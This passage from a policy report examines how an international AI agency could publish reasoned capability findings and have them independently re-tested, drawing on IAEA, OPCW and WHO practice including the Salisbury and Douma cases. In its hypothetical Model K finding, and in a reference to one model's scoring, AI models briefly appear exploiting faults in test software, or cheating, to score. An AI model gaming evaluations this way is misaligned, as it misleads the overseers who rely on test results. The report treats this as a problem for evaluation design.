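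Some disagreements remained. The IAEA called its list of six factors exhaustive. Berdennikov replied that the contents of each factor were only examples, so a factor's meaning could change without the Board's approval. He still considered the factors of cooperation and past experience subjective, because they depended on the Secretariat's opinion. Mayhew answers that time stamps can measure much of a state's cooperation. They can, but staff still have to judge how many extra inspections a late report should bring.

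The hardest disagreement concerned information from other governments. Berdennikov wanted staff to disclose the origin of anything they had not gathered through their own inspections, and to defend its credibility in open discussion at the Board. Carnegie Endowment (2014) said that Russia had raised good questions at the symposium where he spoke, and that the IAEA had to answer them to governments' satisfaction. The 2014 report said that such information was a very small part of the total, compared with about 700,000 accounting entries a year from states themselves, and that some of it had turned out not to be credible. Mayhew adds that the IAEA quickly rejected as "not authentic" information that the United States had used to justify invading Iraq. That is a good reason to trust the staff's judgment, but it gives an accused state no way to check the next case. The matter was still open years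 later, when US and Russian experts working on *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Russian research centre, again discussed how the agency draws conclusions and uses outside information.

Explaining the method also had a drawback. Rockwood warned that some states were using the debate to question whether the IAEA could look for undeclared material at all. Some argued that staff could follow up signs of secret activity but could not search for them, an argument she called disingenuous. If that view had prevailed, a state such as Iran could have blocked investigations that the Board had considered legitimate since the early 1990s. An AI agency's founders could reduce this risk by settling in the treaty what staff may look for, so that staff would have to explain only their method.

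The agency could keep some of its method private. The IAEA's plan for each state is an internal document, and staff discuss the relevant parts with that state. An AI secretariat could likewise publish its rules for choosing tests but keep the tests private.

### How sure staff must be

A published method should include a standard of proof. The OPCW's investigators name a perpetrator when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person or force was responsible. To meet this standard, they need reliable evidence from which a reasonable person could draw the same conclusion. A criminal court would also require them to exclude every other explanation.

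A single threshold also hides how strong the evidence is, because a case that barely passes gets the same wording as an overwhelming one. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the United Nations ran from 2015 to 2017, graded evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient. Readers learn more from such grades, although the parties then have another thing to dispute.

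The IAEA also grades its wording, but its annual conclusions depend on how much its staff could examine. The broadest conclusion requires an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places.

| Wording | Who uses it | What it commits staff to |
|---|---|---|
| "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | IAEA, for states with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol | They found no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
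| "Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | IAEA, for states without the protocol, or with it but with evaluations still under way | They found no sign of diversion of declared material, and they draw no conclusion about undeclared material |
| "Very likely" | IAEA, in 2011, on whether a destroyed building in Syria had been a reactor | They consider a specific allegation much more probable than not |
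| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | OPCW, on who carried out a chemical attack | They have enough reliable evidence to support the accusation, though other explanations may remain possible |

The difference between the first two rows matters for AI. Staff who test only the model a developer hands over can report on that model, but not on whether the developer has a stronger one. The agency should state this limit in its findings as plainly as the IAEA does with the word "declared" in its conclusions.

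Finding no violation is informative only if staff would probably have found one had it existed. The IAEA sets target detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20% for declared material, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Suppose staff think there is a 5% chance that a state has diverted material, and their inspections never raise a false alarm. If an inspection with a 90% chance of detection finds nothing, the probability of diversion falls to about 0.5%. With a 20% chance of detection, it falls only to about 4%.

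AI testers have no agreed figure for the chance that their elicitation would reveal a capability. A secretariat could estimate this chance by hiding known capabilities in practice models and counting how many its testers find. Even simple statistics would help. If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 5% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who tried 100 times at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

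To declare an international emergency, the WHO's Director-General has to judge whether an extraordinary event poses a risk to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General often has to make this judgment while basic facts about the disease are uncertain. An AI treaty could accept a similar judgment as grounds for a short pause but require stronger proof for a lasting restriction. In either case, staff would have to say which standard they had applied.

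### What a reasoned AI finding should contain

A finding needs enough detail for the developer to answer it and for outside scientists to examine it. No agency has settled the contents, but the problems with recent evaluations suggest a minimum:

- The exact model version, and whether its safety filters were on. A later update may behave differently.
- The access staff had, for instance to the model's hidden reasoning or its weights, and any limits the developer set on what they could report.
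- The elicitation: prompts, tools, computing budget and hours of effort. The choice of harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores.
- The tasks, and why success at them is evidence of the capability named in the agreement.
- The scoring rules, including the treatment of cheating, which decided GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Staff should fix these rules before they see the results.
- The uncertainty, with the number of attempts and a range around each estimate.
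- Contrary evidence, such as failed runs, conflicting tests and the developer's own results.
- The standard of proof, and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.
- What would change the conclusion, so that the developer knows what evidence to produce.

Suppose staff had tested an imaginary system called Model K for its ability to break into computer networks. A bad finding might read:

> The secretariat has comprehensively evaluated Model K using advanced methods and considered all relevant information. It concludes that the model has significant cyber capabilities of concern.

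The developer cannot answer this, because it does not mention any test. "Significant" has no defined threshold, and the same sentence would fit almost any recent model. A better finding would be longer but still manageable:

> Staff tested version 4.2 of Model K, which the developer supplied on 3 March without safety filters. They could read its outputs and reasoning but could not retrain it. Two teams spent 300 hours on elicitation and gave the model a command line, web search and a memory tool. The agreement restricts systems that can complete at least half of a set of network-intrusion tasks. Model K completed 26 of 40 (65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%). Staff counted three other runs as failures because the model exploited a fault in the test software. Counting them as successes would raise the total to 29. Model K completed only one of the eight tasks that would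 take an expert more than a day, and no test included active defenders. Staff have reasonable grounds to believe that Model K meets the threshold. They would withdraw the finding if it completed less than half of a new set of tasks in a re-test, or if the developer showed that the solutions were in its training data.

The developer could still contest this finding by pointing out that the lower end of the interval is right at the threshold, or by arguing that tasks without defenders are too easy to count as evidence. These are useful objections that nobody could have made about the first version.

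### Evidence that staff cannot publish

Developers and governments will ask the agency's staff to withhold evidence for several reasons, and the reason should determine who may see the evidence and how long it stays secret.

When the evidence includes a trade secret, such as a training technique, staff can still give the developer their complete reasons, because the developer already knows the secret. Sharing those reasons with other governments is harder, since their own companies might profit from what they learn. Krawec suggests that developers could submit inventories of their data-centre hardware confidentially to a central body, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA, because developers might be more willing to take part if the body protected their information. Many such secrets lose their value within a year or two because AI moves so fast, so the secrecy could have an expiry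 date.

When evidence comes from intelligence, it usually has to be kept from the assessed state. A government that intercepted messages about a hidden model would not want the model's owners to learn how it did so. Iran has complained that it did not receive documents behind allegations against it, and any state in that position would struggle to defend itself.

The IAEA's practice offers a partial answer because, as Mayhew explains, staff can act on an allegation only if it names a location that inspectors can go and check. A tip can therefore start an inquiry, but the inspectors' own results should support the conclusion. An AI secretariat could go further and require every finding to rest on at least one ground that is sufficient by itself and that staff can disclose to the assessed state, similar to what the EU's highest court required in *Kadi*. Staff would then sometimes be unable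 to make a finding about a real danger, for example if a credible source described a model that inspectors never located. They could still report an unresolved concern, and any refusal of access, without claiming to have established a capability.

Publishing dangerous technical detail harms the public, whoever reads it. If a model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, the finding should report that it did so and leave out the instructions. A few qualified experts outside the secretariat should still check the instructions, since staff could be wrong about whether they would work. Such details may have to stay secret permanently.

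Test items also need protection, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass. Staff could publish a few samples and a statistical description of the rest, then release the whole set when they retire it. Even the developer under assessment should not see items that staff still plan to use. But test items can contain mistakes, so the secretariat would need an independent scientist to inspect the ones that decided the result.

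### Reports in layers

An organisation can withhold details and still publish reasons by writing more than one version of its report. The OPCW did this after the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain had asked it to identify the chemical independently. In its public summary of 12 April 2018, the OPCW reported that laboratory analysis confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and that the chemical was of high purity. It did not name the chemical or say who had used it. It gave the name and structure in a classified report available to all its member states, including Russia.

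The arrangement kept technical information about a nerve agent from the public while letting the state under suspicion examine the evidence. But the public could learn only that the OPCW agreed with Britain, and had to rely on the British government to learn what Britain had found. The differences between the public and confidential versions also made a misleading leak possible. Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory working for the OPCW had detected BZ, a different chemical. The OPCW had to explain publicly that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample, which was unrelated to Salisbury and had been sent to test the laboratory's work. A sentence about control samples in the original summary would have made Lavrov's claim much less effective.

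Every year, the IAEA's Director General sends the Board a restricted report with conclusions for all states, and the Board then authorises the release of a shorter statement, with some background and a summary. The full report for 2014 (IAEA, 2015) includes details such as sample processing and the development of inspection equipment. Mayhew notes that these restricted reports have often leaked. An AI agency should therefore write its confidential version on the assumption that it might become public, and keep the most dangerous details in a separate file.

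The IAEA's system rests on a strict duty of confidentiality. Under paragraph 5 of the model agreement, the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may give the Board specific information about a state only as far as its work requires. It can publish summarised information about a state's nuclear material only if the Board approves and the states directly concerned agree. The IAEA also says that staff see safeguards information only if their duties require it, and that they must keep it secret even after they leave.

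These rules help explain why states let inspectors in, and developers would probably demand similar rules. But the consent rule would be a mistake for AI findings. If an assessed state could block publication, it would block the adverse findings and publish the clearances. Hospitals and banks in other countries would then unknowingly keep using a dangerous system. The treaty should let states and developers argue for withholding particular details, but not the conclusion.

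Someone then has to settle disputes over secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, under which the Director-General investigates alleged leaks, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. Disputes between a member state and the OPCW itself go to the Confidentiality Commission, a body under the Conference of member states. The Commission deals with breaches, where someone disclosed too much. An AI agency would also need a remedy for excessive secrecy, because a developer could label every test result a trade secret and leave the public version almost empty. The agency could give a similar commission the power to release material if the party claiming secrecy could not show what harm publication would cause.

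For an AI agency, three versions would probably be enough. The public version would state the conclusion, the standard of proof, the general method, the main results with their uncertainty, and what kinds of evidence staff had left out and why. Member states and the developer would receive a fuller report, with different parts removed for each. Independent reviewers would see the whole file, including the intelligence if the government that supplied it agreed. They would also confirm that the public version fairly represented the rest, since readers without access could not know whether the omitted evidence contradicted the conclusion. If the supplying government refused, staff should say in the public version that nobody outside the secretariat had checked that part of the evidence.

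### Empty reasons and timid staff

Officials who must always give reasons may come to rely on standard phrases. The IAEA's annual safeguards statement was nearly identical from year to year until the 1990s, according to Mayhew. In its statement for 1990, the agency reported no sign of diversion and considered it reasonable to conclude that material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. At the time, Iraq was secretly working on several methods of enriching uranium. The next year's statement was far more useful because the agency admitted that limits in its information and practices could let a breach go undetected, especially at undeclared sites.

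Giving reasons evidently did not prevent failure when those reasons left out what staff had been unable to see. A list of required contents makes empty phrases harder to write, though officials can also fill in a form mechanically. As a crude test, reviewers could send back any finding that would still make sense with another model's name in it.

A more worrying possibility is that staff who expect a public attack on every sentence may choose weaker words or avoid making a finding at all. The IAEA's experience gives this some support. The agency stopped using the phrase "information-driven safeguards" after a small group of states objected to it, taking it to mean that intelligence would guide inspections. But the agency kept the method. Having to explain it delayed its expansion, but the number of states with tailored plans still grew from 53 in 2014, when staff published the long explanation,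 to 131 by the end of 2019.

This record is only mildly reassuring, because accusing a powerful state takes more courage than defending a general method. To help with this, an AI agency should require the same standard of reasoning for clearances and inconclusive results as for restrictions. If staff had to give full reasons only when they restricted a model, clearing it would be easier, and the agency would tend to miss dangers. The IAEA draws a conclusion every year for each state with a safeguards agreement, so its staff cannot avoid a difficult case by not mentioning it.

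## Independent scientific review: repeating the tests and questioning the judgment

Written reasons offer protection only if competent outsiders examine them, either by re-testing the system or by checking whether the secretariat's conclusion follows from the evidence. Re-testing has been used for longer and is better documented, mostly in chemistry.

### How the OPCW checks a chemical sample

Suppose inspectors at a chemical plant suspect that a liquid contains a banned agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the main rules for what happens next, and OPCW practice supplies the detail:

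1. Representatives of the plant or the state take a sample while the inspectors watch. Inspectors may take it themselves if the other side has agreed in advance.
2. A chemist divides the sample into eight portions. According to the OPCW, the inspected state receives one, inspectors use two for analysis on the spot, and five stay in reserve for laboratories elsewhere.
3. If the Director-General approves outside analysis, staff seal the portions in a container that shows any tampering and escort it to the OPCW's own laboratory. Chemists there check the seals and weigh the vials.
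4. The chemists prepare a control sample, to which they have added a known chemical, and a blank, which contains no listed chemical. Both look the same as the real sample.
5. The Director-General selects at least two designated laboratories from an approved list, and each receives a vial of all three.
6. OPCW staff compare the results and describe the laboratories' equipment and methods in the final report.

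Each step answers an accusation a state might make. A state with its own portion can have it tested and contradict the inspectors. Seals and escorts make it hard to claim that someone altered the sample on the way. The control and the blank are used to test the laboratories, since a laboratory that misses the chemical in the control may have missed something in the real sample too. The control sample that Lavrov cited as evidence in the Salisbury case served this purpose.

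The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the whole procedure. A laboratory in Singapore prepared a liquid, and laboratories in South Africa, Britain and the United States analysed it. All three found the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank, identified the same listed chemical in the real sample, and delivered their reports within the 14 days allowed. One laboratory also found a second listed chemical after concentrating the sample considerably. The minimum concentration for reporting was set at 1 to 10 parts per million, so the other two may have had no reason to search that hard. Even in chemistry, two competent laboratories can report different results because one made more effort, a milder form of the problem of elicitation.

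The OPCW controls who may do this work. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States, as of March 2026. A laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests. In its last three, it must have earned three As, or two As and a B.

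The most recent of these tests ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped with the marking. The OPCW (2026) awarded 14 As, eight Bs, three Cs and two Ds, counting the two assisting laboratories. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because it had not supplied enough data to support any of the identifications. Participants had two weeks to comment on their results. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy before entering the next test.

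The grades seem to reflect competence more than politics. Both Russian laboratories and the Iranian one earned only As between 2023 and 2025, while laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania received Cs or Ds. The OPCW had temporarily suspended four laboratories when it published the March list, and a suspended laboratory receives no real samples. A government that distrusts the OPCW can see that its own scientists passed the same test as everyone else's, and that failure has consequences.

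Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that a laboratory drops a grade if it misses one chemical, but fails the test and loses its designation if it reports one that is absent. The harsher penalty for false positives makes sense for the OPCW, because a false accusation of making chemical weapons could cause an international crisis. An AI agency could not simply copy this rule, because a laboratory that feared only false positives would learn not to report doubtful findings, and a missed capability might do more harm than an unnecessary pause.

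The system also has gaps. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* confirms that the organisation does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case. This shields the laboratories from pressure, but outsiders cannot see whether they belonged to governments with an interest in the result. The Convention also does not require the two laboratories to be in different countries. The US Senate approved ratification on the condition that no sample taken on American soil may leave the country for analysis. The United States has two designated laboratories, so in principle both analyses of an American sample could be done in the country. Governments with leading AI developers would probably want the same exception for model weights. An AI treaty should require at least one laboratory from outside the assessed state, even if its staff have to travel to the model.

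### The IAEA's network

IAEA inspectors look for secret nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths ten centimetres square, which pick up dust particles. Wagman, in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, says inspectors first swipe their own clothing, so that analysts can discount anything the inspectors brought with them. They then work in pairs, and only one inspector in each pair touches the dirty cloths. IAEA staff relabel the samples, screen them for radioactivity and assign at least two laboratories to each detailed analysis. They also send quality-control samples that the laboratories cannot tell from real ones, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016).

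Relabelling removes the names of the country and place, so an analyst cannot help a friendly government or harm a hostile one. AI testers would rarely have this protection. They could often recognise a famous model from its style, and many models give their name when asked.

The IAEA also uses outside laboratories because it cannot analyse all its samples itself. It collected over 470 environmental samples in 2021, and 16 external laboratories analysed about 80% of them. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* puts the agency's own capacity at no more than 20% of such samples. The network is small and unevenly spread. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page from the US Savannah River National Laboratory, lists 26 laboratories in 14 countries, including seven in the United States. An AI agency would probably start with a similar imbalance, since most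 organisations that can test the strongest models are in a few countries.

### What counts as the same AI model

In one respect, an AI model is easier to retest than a chemical sample. A nerve agent in storage can break down within weeks, which is why the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) recommended analysing samples as soon as possible. A file of model weights does not decay, and every copy is identical. Staff can calculate a short code from the file, called a cryptographic hash, and a second laboratory can check that its copy produces the same code.

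Two copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently, because the result also depends on the instructions that the developer adds before the user's, the safety filters, the harness, the limits on time and computation, and the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Companies sometimes run a compressed version of a model to save money, and this can slightly change its answers. Even with the randomness set to zero, a model may respond differently to the same prompt, because changes in how the server groups requests can introduce tiny rounding differences. For an AI finding, the "sample" should therefore be the whole configured system, which staff would freeze and store with its software.

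A second laboratory could then check the result in several ways. If it runs the same tasks with the same settings, it can catch clerical mistakes and estimate how much the score varies by chance. If it uses its own prompts and tools, it learns whether the score depended on the first team's skill. If it writes new tasks, it learns whether the model has the general ability or had merely seen similar problems in training. The secretariat would have to specify which check it wanted, because a laboratory that changed everything at once could not tell which change caused a different result.

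Access may be the hardest condition to meet, because developers guard their weights closely and would prefer outside testers to send requests to a company server. The second laboratory would then have to trust that the server ran the right model and handled the testers' requests as it would a customer's. The OPCW has a smaller version of this problem. Some companies require inspectors to run their instrument in a restricted mode to protect trade secrets, and the OPCW admits that this can prevent chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains. A possible compromise is a secure site where the developer keeps custody of the weights and both laboratories work under observation. The agency would keep an encrypted copy that could be opened only with keys from both sides, which would serve the same purpose as the portion of a chemical sample that the inspected state keeps.

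Practice models with hidden capabilities could show how often testers miss something, and they could also serve as control samples. The agency could send each laboratory the system under assessment, one practice model and a blank (a model that staff had good reason to think lacked the skill), without revealing which was which. However, a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one that developed in ordinary training, so this would be a weaker test of competence than a chemist's control sample.

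### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

The nearest thing to a laboratory network for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies, most of them called AI safety institutes, and they have run three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who led it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
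| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model, as a trial of international testing |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the first exercise a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given.

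In the second, the institutes wanted a shared method for testing models in many languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that they translated over 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five types of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. People and another AI model both judged the answers, and they did not always agree. A laboratory that relied on the automated judge alone could therefore have reported a different result from the same answers. The participants concluded that human judges needed clearer guidelines and that translators had to adapt prompts to the local culture.

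The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. UK AISI lists participants from nine governments and bodies, including Kenya and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because methods for testing agents were so new, the participants focused more on how to run the tests than on the models' scores.

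These exercises show that institutes on several continents can agree on a test and run it together. They are not yet equivalent to the OPCW's re-testing, because nobody graded the institutes against a known answer, no restriction depended on the results, and the participants were mostly on good terms. The United States is missing from the published lists for the second and third exercises, and China took part in none. The OPCW's network is credible largely because rivals belong to it, so an AI network would need to include at least those two countries.

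### When two laboratories disagree

Chemists usually test whether a substance is present, whereas AI testers often measure how frequently a model succeeds, and a small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate. In a hypothetical case, an agreement restricts any system that can complete a certain intrusion task at least half the time, and two laboratories each run the same system on the task ten times.

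| Test | Successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 6 of 10 | 60% | about 31% to 83% |
| Second laboratory | 3 of 10 | 30% | about 11% to 60% |
| Both together | 9 of 20 | 45% | about 26% to 66% |

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a success rate, and it works better for small samples than the simplest textbook method. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of runs, its two ends are

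(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If laboratories calculated such intervals for many different tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The developer would cite the second laboratory's result, and a rival government would cite the first. Neither would be justified, because every interval in the table includes 50%. The first result is compatible with a true rate well below the threshold, and the second is compatible with one above it. The two results do not clearly contradict each other either, because if the system's true rate were exactly 50%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

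Pooling the results narrows the range but does not settle the question. The number of runs needed, *n*, depends on the distance, *d*, between the observed rate and the 50% threshold. The 95% interval excludes 50% only when *n* is larger than about 0.96/*d*². A system that succeeded 30% of the time would need 25 runs, one at 60% would need 97, and one at 45% would need 385. If each run took a day of computing and an expert's supervision, 385 runs could be too expensive, and a system very close to the threshold might never get a clear result.

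Pooling also assumes that both laboratories tested the same thing. If the first used better tools, the average of 45% describes neither set-up. For a question about danger, the better set-up matters more, as with Astra's two harnesses. But always taking the highest score can overstate a system's ability. A system with a true success rate of 30% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in six or more of ten runs. If five laboratories each did ten runs, the chance that at least one would see this is about 22%.

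The agency should therefore set the number of runs and the method of combining results before testing starts. If the laboratories still disagreed, a third could run a larger test with the better set-up and fresh tasks. If the interval still included 50%, the standard and burden of proof would determine the outcome.

### Panels of experts: mpox and swine flu

Repeating an intrusion test on a practice network cannot show whether the test is good evidence about a real one. That requires judgment, and the WHO has experience asking outside experts for theirs at short notice.

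In 2022 mpox, a viral disease that had mostly circulated in parts of Africa, spread to dozens of other countries. The Emergency Committee advised in June against declaring an international emergency. It met again on 21 July but could not agree. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. On 23 July, with more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories, he became the first director-general to declare an emergency without the committee's support.

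The WHO published the arguments on both sides. Supporters of a declaration pointed out that cases were rising, that official figures probably missed many, and that the outbreak met the definition in the International Health Regulations. Opponents replied that about a dozen countries had most of the cases, that few patients became seriously ill, and that the outbreak showed early signs of levelling off in some places. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma against men who have sex with men, the group with most of the cases.

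The members, then, disagreed less about the data than about what a declaration would achieve. An AI agency could avoid this confusion by asking its panel only whether the evidence supported the finding, and leaving the consequences to others. Like the WHO, it should publish the minority's reasons. The director-general could still overrule the panel but would have to answer its specific objections. This would give the panel less power than a veto would, although a director-general who repeatedly ignored good objections would soon lose credibility.

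The WHO had learned to be open after the 2009 H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic. It had named only the chair of its Emergency Committee, to protect the members from pressure. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so the committee's advice was worth a lot of money to manufacturers. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that drug companies had paid experts who had helped to write earlier WHO guidance on pandemics. A report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also criticised the secrecy. The WHO released the members' names that August, when it declared the pandemic over.

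A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported to the World Health Assembly in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's decisions. It thought secrecy might have suited a single meeting but was a poor choice for a committee that served for many months, because it made people suspect the WHO had something to hide. The review also found the WHO's procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest inadequate, and recommended publishing the names, backgrounds and relationships of such a committee's members when they took up their posts.

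The review is reasonable evidence that the advice was honest, but it would have reassured critics more if the Director-General, whose own decisions were under review, had not appointed the committee. An AI agency would face the same suspicion with more reason, since many AI experts have worked for a leading developer or own shares in one. It should publish its advisers' interests before they give advice.

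### Standing advisory boards

The OPCW and the IAEA also have permanent boards of scientists, which mostly advise on methods. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, whom the Director-General appoints from candidates that governments nominate. In 2016, after consulting the scientific literature and nine designated laboratories, it answered three questions from the Director-General about storing samples and made ten recommendations, one of which was to keep a collection of reference samples for later study. A working group on investigative science considered how investigators can protect the chain of custody and check that digital images are authentic (OPCW 2020). The IAEA's counterpart, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, has about 20 experts, whom the agency's Director General also appoints.

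Such boards help a secretariat to improve but are less suited to challenging it. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board wrote in the same 2016 paper that the designated laboratories' findings "will always be scientifically accurate", because of the checks in place. Those checks are strong, but no board should promise that laboratories will never make a mistake. Laboratories regularly fail the OPCW's own tests, which is why it keeps testing them. A board that answers the director-general's questions is also unlikely to take up a complaint about a particular case unless the director-general asks it to. The OPCW ran into this problem in its most bitter scientific dispute.

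### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were attacking. One yellow gas cylinder lay on a roof terrace over a hole in the concrete, and another lay on a bed in a top-floor room of a different building. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which could decide whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In its final report of 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Outside engineers commissioned by the mission concluded that falling cylinders could have caused the damage.

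In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked engineering assessment bearing the name of Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought an exploding mortar round or rocket explained the hole in the terrace better than a falling cylinder did. He concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand. If he was right, opponents of the government might have staged the scene. The mission's report did not mention his assessment.

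WikiLeaks published more documents later that year. A second inspector had complained in 2018 that a draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence, partly because it did not make clear how low the concentrations of some chlorine compounds were. According to notes of another meeting, toxicologists doubted that the victims' symptoms were consistent with chlorine.

Critics, including the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, asked the organisation to let all the inspectors present their evidence and have scientists examine the disagreement. In January 2020, Russia arranged an informal meeting of Security Council members, where Henderson spoke by video. That October, Russia invited Bustani to address the Council itself, but Western members objected, and the proposal failed with three votes in favour, six against and six abstentions. In 2021, a group of public figures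 and former OPCW officials repeated the request for a hearing.

Director-General Arias said in 2019 that Henderson's paper pointed towards who was responsible, a question outside the mission's mandate, so he had it passed to the new Investigation and Identification Team. In February 2020 he released the results of an inquiry into the leaks, which found that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. According to the OPCW, Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had worked with incomplete information, while the other inspector had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Henderson and his supporters disputed this account of his role. Arias stood by the mission's report and refused to reopen it.

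The Investigation and Identification Team published its own report on Douma on 27 January 2023. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. It drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and computer models of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. It also considered the theory that someone had staged the scene but found no concrete evidence for it.

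The 2023 report makes the official account much more likely than the alternative, because it combines many kinds of evidence and addresses the critics' main scenario. Arias was also right that a dissenting inspector may be mistaken. However, the inquiry into the leaks could determine only whether the inspectors had broken the rules, not whether Henderson's engineering was sound. The OPCW did not examine the scenario in detail until nearly four years after the leak, and its own staff did the work. Throughout that time, Syria and Russia could cite the unanswered objections.

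The Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's own treaty, already provided a better model by allowing the report of an ordinary inspection to include "differing observations made by inspectors" as an attachment. The mission worked under separate terms agreed with Syria, so this rule may not have bound it. But if the report had summarised Henderson's argument and explained why the outside engineers disagreed, the leak would have revealed much less.

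A guilty government could use a hearing to delay a decision, attack witnesses or demand expert after expert. An AI agency could limit these risks by giving any staff member who worked on a finding the right to submit a written dissent to an independent panel. The panel would see the whole file in private, hear both sides and publish a short answer by a fixed date. It would need members with the relevant skills, since chemists could not have judged the hole in the terrace much better than diplomats.

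### Who would review an AI finding

AI developers have begun to ask outsiders to examine their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their instructions. METR reviewed a fuller version of the report than the public received, but did not repeat the experiments. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered parts of the argument weaker than Anthropic did. This kind of review is more useful than a simple endorsement because it shows readers which steps need better evidence.

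OpenAI did something similar before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff had trained a version for harmful tasks to see how dangerous the models could become if misused. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang examined the method. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The review evidently changed the work, though OpenAI alone decided which advice to follow.

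In both cases the developer chose its reviewers and controlled what they saw. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access, and a company that disliked its reviews could stop inviting it. An international agency could remove that threat by making access a treaty duty. It would then have to decide who chooses the reviewers.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss AI policy. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. A General Assembly draft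 of July 2025 restricted the panel's work to non-military matters.

With this remit, the panel could not review a capability finding. It runs no tests of its own, and a yearly report would come too late for a developer waiting to release a product. The panel could still help by describing where scientists agree on test methods, so that reviewers would not have to argue about the basics for each finding.

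Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, Inquirer Plus reported. The American delegate still complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had made the choice. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly then appointed the members by vote. The careful search did not prevent political objections, and disputes would probably be worse if the panel's opinion could cause a company to lose its product.

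An AI agency might do better to prepare a list of qualified people in advance and draw lots for each case. Governments could nominate candidates, and scientific academies could reject those without the necessary skills. The assessed state and the developer could each refuse one or two names, as parties to a court case can sometimes refuse jurors. Neither the director-general nor a majority of governments could then choose a panel to reach a particular result. However, a random draw might leave out the one person who understood an unusual test, so panels would need the power to call outside experts as witnesses.

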